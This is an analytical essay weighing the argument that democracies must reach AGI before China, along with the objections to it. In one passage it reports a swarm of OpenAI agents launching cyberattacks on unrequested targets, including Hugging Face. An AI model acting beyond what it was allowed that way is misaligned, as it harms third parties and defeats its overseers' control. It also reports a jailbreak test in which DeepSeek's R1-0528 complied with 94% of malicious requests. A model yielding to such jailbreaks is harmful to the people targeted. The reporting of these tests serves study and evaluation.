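# Would a China-first AGI entrench repression? The argument, the objections and the evidence on whether China can catch up

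## What a China-first AGI would mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A China-first AGI would mean that a developer under Chinese jurisdiction builds such a system before anyone else does. Many people who work on AI policy in the United States consider this one of the worst outcomes the technology could bring. They expect the Party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it controls) to use AGI to watch and censor its own population more closely, break into foreign computer networks, meddle in foreign politics, and perhaps make its own rule permanent. They conclude that democracies must build AGI first. Some critics reply that there is no single point at which one side wins the competition, and others argue that an AGI built in California would be dangerous too.

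People disagree partly because "China wins the AI race" can mean at least three things, and the harms they fear do not all follow from the same one.

### The terms

AGI has no agreed test, so two governments could examine the same system and disagree about whether it is AGI. This is a problem for a theory that depends so heavily on who builds AGI first. Related terms do not solve it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the US company behind the Claude models, uses "transformative AI" instead. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department bureau that licenses exports, now writes "super intelligence" where most people would write "AI", and the chips it refers to are already used in data centers.

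A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date, so last year's frontier model may be unremarkable today. The capability gap between the US and China is therefore the number of months between a US model reaching a measured level of capability and a Chinese model matching it.

Compute is the computing power, in practice advanced chips, that developers use to train models and then run them for customers. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from a Washington research institute, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 took about 25,000 chips and cites experts who think a single frontier model could take millions by 2030. Chips differ a good deal in power, so analysts often convert a stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

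Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. The owner of an open-weight model publishes this list, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Many Chinese firms publish their weights, while most of the top American models stay closed, according to the *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), which the Brookings Institution China specialist gave to a US House committee. An owner cannot take back a model once its weights are published, and anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards.

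Distillation means sending a stronger model many questions and training another model to produce similar answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but the dispute is over unauthorized distillation, which the stronger model's owner forbids. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have done it through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that this and access to American chips are the two main reasons they have stayed close to American developers. Chan agrees that the campaigns are serious, but he does not think they fully explain the progress of Chinese developers, who also publish innovations that American researchers recognize as genuine.

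Export controls are the US and allied rules that require a license to supply advanced chips or chipmaking tools to Chinese companies. Since November 2026, the US rules have also covered large amounts of rented computing, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using chips in another company's data center without receiving them.

### Who might build it

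Six Chinese developers matter most here.

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, began as an offshoot of a hedge fund. It has no listed shares, though it may list in 2027, and its founder Liang Wenfeng holds 67.4% of it, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026).
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, has a team that makes the Qwen models. Its shares trade in Hong Kong and New York.
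- Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. It is unlisted, with Alibaba and Tencent among its backers, and The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* gives its plans in the title.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models. It joined the Hong Kong exchange on 8 January 2026, as IT之家's *智谱：公司英文名称已变更为Z.AI Co,Ltd* (2026) records.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes Doubao, China's most popular chatbot. It is unlisted and has no date for going public, according to The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation*.
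- Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models. Its shares trade in Hong Kong.

Their main US counterparts are OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which makes the Grok models through its AI arm, xAI. All except OpenAI are publicly traded. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts OpenAI's expected listing in 2027 at the earliest.

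None of these companies is a state enterprise, so all of them, listed or not, are private in the sense that matters for politics. But in China, private ownership is limited evidence of independence from the state. The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator* lists two state-owned companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, among DeepSeek's new shareholders. The US government restricted Z.ai's access to American technology in 2025, alleging that the company had helped the Chinese military with AI research; Z.ai replied that the decision had no factual basis. The Straits Times' *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute* reports that four of Z.ai's founders worked on a project partly funded by an institute that Britain's security service ties to China's main spy agency, though it is unclear what the founders knew of those ties.

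Shareholding is therefore a poor guide. A more useful category is the state-aligned program, meaning AI development that the state directs, or whose results it can claim, whoever owns the company. The distinction between directing and claiming matters because a China-first AGI could come from a company that wanted it more than Beijing did. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy rather than to build AGI, while DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk of building it. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that Liang repeated that commitment to investors in May. If such a company built AGI first, the fear of what the Party-state would do with it would rest on the state's power to claim the result.

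### What "democratic" and "authoritarian" describe

Both words describe how a country chooses, restrains and removes its rulers. American voters can vote a government out, and courts and newspapers can obstruct it while it is in office. Chinese citizens cannot vote the Communist Party out of power, and the courts and the press answer to the party.

Neither word describes a company, since citizens elect the management of neither Anthropic nor DeepSeek. Products also cross between political systems. Chan notes, for example, that Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Neither word describes a people, either. Anthropic states that its concern is with powerful authoritarian systems and not with the Chinese people. The Chinese people would be the first to suffer from better tools of repression.

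In this contrast, "democracies" often means only the United States, since every frontier developer is American in the future that Anthropic hopes for. Democratic restraint is also a matter of degree, and it can weaken. Calling the United States a democracy describes its institutions now, not how well they would hold up once the government had AGI.

### The debate in dates

- July 2017: China's government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.
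- October 2022: the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.
- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that the United States had to stay ahead of China.
- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models on reasoning tasks.
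- May 2026: Anthropic published its paper, with two scenarios for the US-China competition in 2028.
- November 2026: the United States extended its export controls to rented computing, in a rule that Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) summarizes.

### First, level, or ahead for good

A China-first AGI means that a Chinese developer reaches AGI before anyone else, even if an American developer follows three months later. This differs from Chinese parity, in which the two countries' models reach each new level at about the same time and neither side has an advantage it can rely on. It also differs from a lasting Chinese lead, in which Chinese developers are ahead and nobody else can catch up. Being first does not guarantee a lasting lead. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union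 tested its own in August 1949.

Writers on the subject do not always distinguish a China-first AGI from China keeping pace. Anthropic warns in the introduction to its paper of Chinese firms "even overtaking America", but in the scenario that follows, Chinese models are still a few months behind, so China is at most keeping pace.

The argument that the first country to build AGI would stay ahead needs a further premise, usually that AGI would speed up AI research itself, so that its first owner could improve it faster than rivals could follow. CSIS says strategic planners believe the first country to reach AGI will found a "hundred-year dynasty". Anthropic also expects advantages to compound, because more compute allows more experiments, experiments yield better algorithms, and the resulting models help build their successors. Yet its paper describes a continuing contest rather than a race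 with a finish line. If the compounding depends on compute, it favors whoever has the most chips, and a Chinese developer that reached AGI first with fewer chips might not stay ahead for long, which complicates the case for fearing a China-first AGI in particular.

CSIS thought that, at least for a time, China could reach AGI first with fewer chips than the United States. It projected that the United States would have about three times as many AI chips as China at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. But it considered the national total the wrong measure, because only one developer needs enough chips to reach the frontier, and China could probably gather enough to match the largest American training runs of the day, which used about 100,000. CSIS expected piecing together chips in this way to fail once a single model required millions. On that analysis, getting ahead once is much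 easier than staying ahead, so evidence that China can get ahead is weak evidence that it can keep a lead.

A country could also be ahead without having the best model if it leads in diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors into everyday use by firms, armies and government offices. It might develop AGI second and still be the first to put it into every police station. Anthropic concedes that faster adoption in China could outweigh having weaker models.

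### Which harm needs which situation

Deeper repression at home mainly means tighter control over what people can read, say and find out, through censorship, propaganda and surveillance. For this the Party-state needs a capable model and the will to use it, but it does not need to reach AGI first. A police department in Xinjiang, where surveillance of ethnic minorities has been heaviest, can use a model just as well at home if an American company has an equally good one. If American developers reach AGI and Chinese developers follow eight months later, the American lead delays the police by eight months, unless the United States uses that time to keep AGI out of Chinese hands for longer. The argument that democracies must be first because of repression inside China is therefore incomplete until it explains what the leader would do with its lead.

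Who builds AGI first matters more for intrusion and interference abroad, because one side's attacks meet the other side's defenses. Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and chain them together without human direction. Selected partners received it in April 2026, and Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Party-state could have used it against American infrastructure before the defenders had anything comparable. A lead of a few months would be enough. Parity would bring a milder version of the same danger, and covert influence campaigns or exports of surveillance equipment may need only cheap models that work well enough.

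Whether a regime could rule permanently depends on entrenchment, a change that makes it harder to remove or reform. An entrenched regime is not necessarily more repressive. A government can become harsher and more fragile at the same time, or it can relax because nobody is left who could threaten it. People usually expect AGI to entrench a regime because rulers have always depended on human enforcers, who can refuse orders, and AGI might end that dependence. If that is right, the Chinese government could entrench itself without developing AGI first, as long as it gets AGI and keeps control of it. It would need a lasting lead only to become a power that no other country could check, which is the larger fear.

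Critics reject different steps of the argument. Those who see no decisive race deny that reaching AGI first would bring a lasting lead, and some doubt that Beijing is racing to build AGI. Those who distrust an American lead can agree that all three harms would follow, because they dispute only the remedy.

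## The case that democracies must reach AGI first

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the argument its best-known early form in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He predicted that AI systems would soon automate AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year or less. He thought a country with a lead of a year or two at that point would have a military advantage like the one the American coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He also argued that a dictator with the same systems could staff his army and police with robots that always obeyed him, and would no longer need to fear a coup.

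Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since made the case at the greatest length, in essays published between October 2024, when *Machines of Loving Grace* appeared, and November 2026. He prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI and compares it to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is much more capable than a system that merely matches skilled people. Readers who expect only the weaker system have more reason to doubt his claims about war than his claims about repression, because watching a population depends more on having many competent workers than on genius.

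The argument is spread over several texts, but it can be put as six premises:

1. Rulers have always needed people to carry out repression, and people sometimes refuse.
2. AGI could do this work instead.
3. The Party-state would obtain AGI and use it in this way, at home and abroad.
4. The country that builds AGI first would gain a lasting advantage over the others.
5. Democracies would use that advantage better than the Party-state would.
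6. Government policy can still determine which country leads.

If all six are true, democracies should act now to build AGI first and to stay ahead afterwards.

### Repression without people

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei names several tools that could replace human enforcers. Armed drones could follow every citizen. Software could read billions of conversations and infer who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. An AI companion that had known someone for years could gradually bring their opinions into line with the government's. This is a forecast about machines that nobody has built, and if it is wrong, the main reason to fear that AGI would make a regime permanent is gone. There would still be reason to fear harsher repression, because even AI that only helps human officers read more messages makes repression easier.

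The prediction that the Party-state would use AGI this way is based on its record. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and intercepted communications. It adds that the Chinese army is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Amodei says he worries most about China because no other country combines capable AI developers, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state to the same degree. North Korea is more repressive but worries him less because it has no significant AI industry. After China he lists democracies that are strong in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centers, then AI companies, including his own.

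But how a government treats its own citizens is weak evidence of how it would treat foreigners. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "authoritarian" describes how a country is run internally and does not make it a threat to anyone else. Fear of harm abroad should rest on evidence of what China does abroad, such as the hacking of foreign companies and governments that Anthropic also cites. Someone who finds that evidence weak can still expect AGI to deepen and entrench repression inside China, but has less reason to fear it elsewhere.

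### Why a lead might last

The claim that the first country to reach AGI would stay ahead depends mostly on AI improving itself. Amodei applied this argument to export controls on chips in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He wrote that if China could not obtain millions of advanced chips, the United States and its allies might for a while be the only countries with powerful AI, and might be able to turn that temporary lead into a durable one.

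Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, imagines a country with 100 million AI geniuses, with ten million assigned to military strategy, ten million to manufacturing drones, ten million to weapons research and so on. He suggests that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The comparison depends on factories being able to produce new weapons about as fast as the geniuses design them, which Amodei does not show.

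Amodei does answer two other objections. The first is that nuclear deterrence would be enough protection. He replies that AI might locate missile submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, and that there might never be a clear moment to retaliate against a takeover by surveillance and propaganda. The second is that defenses will improve alongside attacks. He thinks this would happen only if the defenders had AI about as good as the attackers', so the outcome would still depend on who is ahead and by how much.

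There is now some evidence for one part of this argument, the claim that AI speeds up AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. This does not establish that the leader pulls away, because followers can copy some of what the leader discovers. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, regards Anthropic's beliefs about the competition as articles of faith.

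If leads in AI do not last, China would not become too powerful for other countries to check, but it could still repress its own people. Amodei recognizes this and describes a world like that of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several powers have AI, none can defeat the others, and each can oppress its own population. He offers this as a further reason to prevent AI-enabled autocracy.

### What democracies would do with the lead

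In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use its control of the chip supply to gain a clear advantage in AI, turn it into military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that supported the coalition. *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that members would have to share chips and chipmaking tools with one another, deny them to adversaries, defend each other with AI, and reject AI-powered repression at home. Amodei hopes membership would become so attractive that the whole world would eventually join.

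Such a coalition could also put pressure on countries that stayed out. Amodei thinks that if the coalition dominated AI, it could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, and he wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". An American lead might eventually help someone in Xinjiang this way. But this is the weakest part of the case, because Amodei does not explain what would make the Party-state give up a surveillance system it had already built and could run on its own chips.

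He is more careful about whether democracies can be trusted with AGI. He compares them to an immune system, which the body needs but which can turn against it. Because AI tools need so few operators, a democratic government could bypass the soldiers and officials who might now refuse an illegal order. He says democracies should use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He therefore rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He would also ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement and stop government agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk.

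Many of these limits are still proposals, so Amodei's premise is that democracies would use AGI better if they also restrained themselves with laws they have yet to pass. If they didn't, everything he fears from the Party-state would be just as likely, but an American lead would be a much worse remedy.

### Two scenarios for 2028

The belief that policy can still decide who leads depends on when AGI arrives as well as on the US lead in chips. Amodei says China is several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity, and he expects the critical period for building powerful AI to fall within those years. If AGI took fifteen years, chip controls would have to keep working for that long.

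Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the US government has tightened its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, with the gap growing. When an American company releases a much more capable model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. American and allied security teams use that time to shut Chinese hackers out of their networks. Chinese companies sell AI to only a narrow group of autocracies. The US lead deters aggression, attracts allies, and gives Washington leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance.

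In the second scenario, the controls have stayed leaky or become looser, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing has pushed AI into its economy and armed forces faster than the United States has, and its hackers have gained further access to infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba data centers have spread, especially in poorer countries, where they offer cheap, second-tier models. These data centers run on older chips, which China can spare for export because American chips meet part of its domestic demand. On this account, selling American chips to China helps Chinese companies compete with American ones elsewhere.

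American developers are ahead in both scenarios, so the paper makes a stronger case for widening the gap than for fearing a China-first AGI. Even in the good scenario, the main effect for Chinese citizens is that better tools of repression arrive a year or two later.

Anthropic asks for three kinds of policy:

- The US government should close the gaps in export controls, by acting against chip smuggling and restricting both Chinese use of foreign data centers and the supply and servicing of chipmaking tools.
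- It should deter unauthorized distillation, for example by making clear that the practice is illegal and by helping American companies share information about it.
- It should promote exports of American chips and models, so that other countries do not come to depend on Chinese ones.

Congress and the administration have moved furthest on foreign data centers. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to cover rented computing, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic's paper came out. The Commerce Department has since acted on its own with its November 2026 rule.

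Such measures might not produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. Following includes distillation, but also things that no law is likely to stop, such as reading American researchers' blog posts. If that estimate is about right, stopping all of this would only just reach the bottom of Anthropic's range. A longer lead would have to come from something else, presumably a growing shortage of chips.

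### A lead as time for safety

The second argument for a democratic lead is that it would leave time for safety testing, and this applies whatever the Party-state would do with AGI. A developer that is far ahead can spend six months testing a model before releasing it, while one that is level with a rival would fall behind. Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent safety measures, and would make governments reluctant to regulate them.

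Another argument is that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. These figures are a reason to want more careful developers to lead, but they are weak evidence of how any developer would behave with AGI.

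Amodei describes the lead as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully. Aschenbrenner had similarly argued that the difference between a two-year lead and a two-month lead would matter a great deal for safety. The size of the lead therefore limits how far democracies can slow down. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called "absolutely correct" the objection that if American safety laws slowed the United States down, China would "just jump ahead and beat us". His solution was to hold China back too, so that the United States could regulate and still lead.

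The same belief about China leads others to reject any slowdown. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI czar, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Trump answered calls for restraint by saying "whoever wins AI wins". Both men want to keep the lead, while Amodei wants to use part of it to slow down.

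Earlier in 2026, Amodei had called even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He argued that authoritarian countries would keep going. In September, he wrote that companies had to slow the pace at which they improved their models. He cited the acceleration he had seen since the summer and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

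Amodei's condition for any slowdown was that it not allow Beijing to overtake the United States and its allies, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* summarizes. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, but repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first (Amodei, 2026).

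If China kept up its pace, the United States could not take an extra year or two and stay ahead, because its current lead is six or seven months. ChinaTalk argues that China would slow down too. If American companies tested each new model for six more months before releasing it, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limiting American developers' computing power, or their use of AI to automate research, would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

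This helps Amodei's case but is in tension with the rest of his program. An American slowdown would slow China only as long as Chinese developers depended on American models, and Anthropic wants to end much of that dependence. If it succeeded, the United States would have a longer lead, but each month of delay would shorten that lead by closer to a full month. Safety testing and cyber defense also compete for the same lead, because a year used for testing is a year less in which American defenders have better models than Chinese hackers.

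The alternative is for both countries to agree to slow down. Amodei supports coordinating with China on safety as long as the export controls stay in place, and Anthropic thinks such talks go best when the United States is well ahead. Beijing has little reason to like these terms. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. Some critics also doubt that American companies would use a longer lead to be cautious.

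### Who makes the argument, and what they sell

Other laboratory heads share at least part of this view. Sam Altman of OpenAI argued in the Washington Post in July 2024 that the United States and its allies had to prevail over authoritarian governments in AI. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed Amodei's September essay, but their support was for pacing and may not extend to everything Amodei says about China.

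The belief that America must stay ahead crosses party lines in Washington. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". Besides the lopsided House vote on rented computing, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against distillation. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that Trump and Amodei agree that China must be kept from catching up, and that Amodei's call for a lead "as large as possible" echoes the Biden administration. Some think tanks, including CSIS, work from similar assumptions. But a politician can want a US lead for the sake of jobs or military power without accepting all six premises or having any view on whether AGI would entrench the Party-state.

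American AI companies would profit from the policies they recommend. Chinese models are often much cheaper than American ones and threaten to take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Rules against distillation would protect the American companies from some of that competition, and chip controls would leave more chips for them to buy. The US government is also one of their customers. The Decoder reports that Claude runs in classified networks through partners such as Palantir, a data analysis company that also works for US immigration enforcement. Some readers took the September essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing.

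On the other hand, Amodei has asked for regulation that would bind his own company, and he says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Anthropic was also saying that democracies must lead, and must govern the supply of chips, at the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, well before the listing. Its interest does not show that any of the six premises is false, but it is a good reason to check its estimates, such as the 12 to 24 months, against those of people with less at stake.

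Chipmakers such as Nvidia have the opposite interest, because they lose a sale whenever an export license is refused. The usual argument for selling is that America wins if the world, including China, builds its AI on American technology. Amodei compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Trump has kept controls on the most advanced chips but has been open to selling China less powerful ones, such as Nvidia's H200. According to NDTV, however, Beijing has avoided buying them in order to develop its own chip industry.

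## The case that there is no decisive race with China

Jeffrey Ding doubts that the first country to build AGI would gain a large and lasting advantage, because powerful technologies have taken decades to spread. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, doubts that the Chinese government is trying to be first. One can accept either doubt without the other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), for example, take seriously the possibility that AI far beyond human ability would let one country dominate the rest, but see little sign that China is racing to build it (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

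### Why being first may matter little

Ding's reply to Anthropic draws on his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which is about general-purpose technologies. These are technologies, such as electricity or the computer, that keep improving, are used in almost every industry, and bring their full benefits only after other technologies and working habits have adapted to them. Ding argues that countries become great powers by spreading a general-purpose technology across their whole economy, as Wellisz (2024) explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund. Many other scholars think countries do so by dominating a few new industries and profiting from being first.

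American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, according to a New Yorker article that Princeton University Press quotes on its page for Ding's book. Those industries are usually credited with making the United States the world's leading economy. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding makes a similar point about Britain, which he thinks industrialized faster than France and the Netherlands because iron machinery gradually spread through its whole economy.

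The electrification of factories shows why this takes so long. A steam-powered factory had one central engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who just replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The big gains came only when each machine had its own motor, so owners had to rebuild how power moved through the factory, and they needed better machine tools to do it.

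*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) found a similar delay in armed forces. The electric dynamo appeared in 1871 and the steam turbine generator in 1884, but militaries were still finding new uses for electricity in the 1920s and 1930s. They used it for searchlights, submarine engines, aiming guns and wireless communication between ships. Electricity also helped them indirectly, because electrified factories could produce more weapons.

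Ding and Dafoe compare Russia with Britain. In 1904, the Russian military was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, but Russia had a weak electrical industry. Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. As a result, it got less military benefit from electricity than Britain did, despite being first with one of its applications. To test whether the Russian military was simply slow to adopt anything new, Ding and Dafoe also looked at how well Russia kept up with Britain in submarines, a much narrower technology.

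One historical case cannot establish how AI will spread, but it helps explain why Ding is not persuaded by Anthropic's example of drone swarms. Anthropic claims that a regime could field a new model's military capabilities within weeks. Ding notes in his newsletter ChinAI that Anthropic's source for this is a discussion of weapons development in Ukraine, where he thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones. He expects AI to change militaries over decades, as electricity did, mostly through communications, transport and logistics.

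Leads can still be dangerous under Ding's theory. He and Dafoe think that a military backed by a strong civilian industry can exploit a general-purpose technology better than its rivals for a long time, while some other scholars expect such technologies to spread so easily that countries that are behind soon catch up. So Ding's argument counts against a short race with a single winner, but it leaves room for a long competition in which one country gradually becomes much stronger. If he is right, a China that used AI better than anyone else for twenty years would be more dangerous than a Chinese company that reached AGI three months early.

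### How fast China adopts

Ding does not expect China to win that long competition either. He thinks China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is better at producing new technologies than at getting people to use them. He told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. Amodei took the opposite view in January 2025, writing that even if the two countries had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses.

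Ding's main example is cloud computing, in which businesses rent computing from large data centers. China has strong providers such as Alibaba Cloud, but Chinese businesses are half as likely as American ones to use the cloud. This matters for AI because many businesses get their AI through the cloud. In a forthcoming paper, Ding also finds that China is well behind the United States in how well its military and civilian industry share technology, facilities and staff.

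But cloud computing is only a proxy for AI, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Chan (2026) testified that developers now download Chinese models from Hugging Face more often than American ones, and build more new models on top of them. He also said that Unitree, a Chinese company, had made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that Chinese carmakers were trying out humanoid robots on their assembly lines. He credited American startups and established companies with driving adoption across the US economy. None of this measures the share of Chinese and American firms that use AI in their daily work, which is what we most need to know. The downloads come from developers all over the world, and 5,000 robots are very few for a country with as many factories as China.

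Chinese courts may also be slowing the adoption of AI. They have ruled against employers who dismissed workers to replace them with AI, and the government has publicized these rulings. An employer who has to keep paying a worker has less reason to buy software that does the same job. The rulings also suggest that the government is willing to accept slower adoption to protect jobs. But they are weak evidence about AGI, because a government can protect office workers' jobs and still want the best available AI for its army and police.

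How quickly businesses adopt AI is a poor guide to how quickly a state could use it for repression. A police force can use a model to read intercepted messages without waiting for the whole economy to reorganize. China's security agencies already have cameras and databases, and they answer to one party that can order them to use new tools. Ding himself thinks AI's effect on surveillance deserves concern. His evidence is a reason to doubt that China would quickly turn AGI into economic or military dominance, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would quickly use AGI against dissidents.

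### Whether AI will spread like electricity

The obvious reply to Ding is that AI could spread much faster than electricity did. Electricity needed power stations, cables and new machines, whereas AI can reach people through computers and networks they already have. Electrification also needed many engineers and managers who knew how to redesign a factory, and AGI could do much of that work itself.

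AI research is an even harder case for Ding's argument because it requires almost no diffusion. A developer can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready. If automated research produced a large lead, as Amodei expects, it could do so before most hospitals or car factories had changed how they work.

Ding concedes that AI might be different, especially if it speeds up its own development. But he points to an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time, the team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". The engineers' main job became designing the AI agents' working environment and checking their work. If three people at a leading AI company had to reorganize their work this much, Ding argues, a whole economy or army will need a long time to adapt.

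This is good evidence that AI in 2026 needs people to adapt to it, but weaker evidence about AGI, which would need less help. The three engineers also did manage to adapt. One reader commented under Ding's essay that it barely considers that AI might improve massively in a short time, which seems a fair criticism.

Some delays would remain even if the AI needed no help. Rendall and colleagues mention the skeptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. An army that wants a million drones still has to build them, however good the design. Censorship, hacking and the analysis of surveillance data depend much less on new hardware. So the comparison with electricity is more persuasive for economic growth and conventional military power than for the uses of AI that people fear most from the Party-state.

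Ding also objects that predictions of imminent AGI keep slipping. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's paper of May 2026 sets its scenarios in 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says people have told him ever since that AGI is two years away. This is a good reason to distrust precise dates, but a forecast that slips by a year or two could still be much closer to the truth than a forecast of decades. Ding also wrote before the acceleration that Amodei reported from the summer of 2026.

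The case for export controls depends on how soon AI affects national power. If that took ten years or more, China would have time to build its own chip industry, and suppliers would have time to reorganize outside US control. Ding thinks the controls could speed up both. On his timeline, the United States might therefore give up influence over the chip supply in exchange for an AI lead during the years when it mattered least.

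### Two futures or many

Ding also considers Anthropic's two scenarios a false choice. In both, an American set of chips, models and applications competes with a separate Chinese one, whereas companies actually mix the two. For instance, the American startup Perplexity lets its subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and it used to offer a version of DeepSeek's R1 further trained to remove its censorship.

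Ding's larger complaint is that it is "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to authoritarian repression becoming entrenched worldwide. He compares this with the belief that the internet would bring democracy everywhere, which also assumed that a technology determines politics. He is right that the leap needs an argument. But one reason the internet did not liberate China is that the Party-state learned to control it, as people fear it would with AGI. The comparison is more reassuring about other countries, whose governments would have to choose repression for themselves.

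### A race that one side is running

Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection is about what China wants. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points out that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and says that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote before their paper with Rendall, also denies that a race to AGI was under way, though it acknowledges that the rhetoric had shifted in that direction.

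The story of a race with China has been useful to American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, gives several examples. In 2017, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests made a similar argument.

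That does not make the story false, and the real test of it is Chinese policy and behavior.

The race metaphor is also flawed because a race has a finish line. Lawfare describes military AI as a continuing accumulation of dangerous capabilities with no fixed endpoint, in which rivals rapidly copy what the leader learns. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, likewise rejects the picture of a zero-sum contest between two superpowers. This objection would be much weaker if AI began to improve itself so quickly that rivals could no longer stay close by copying.

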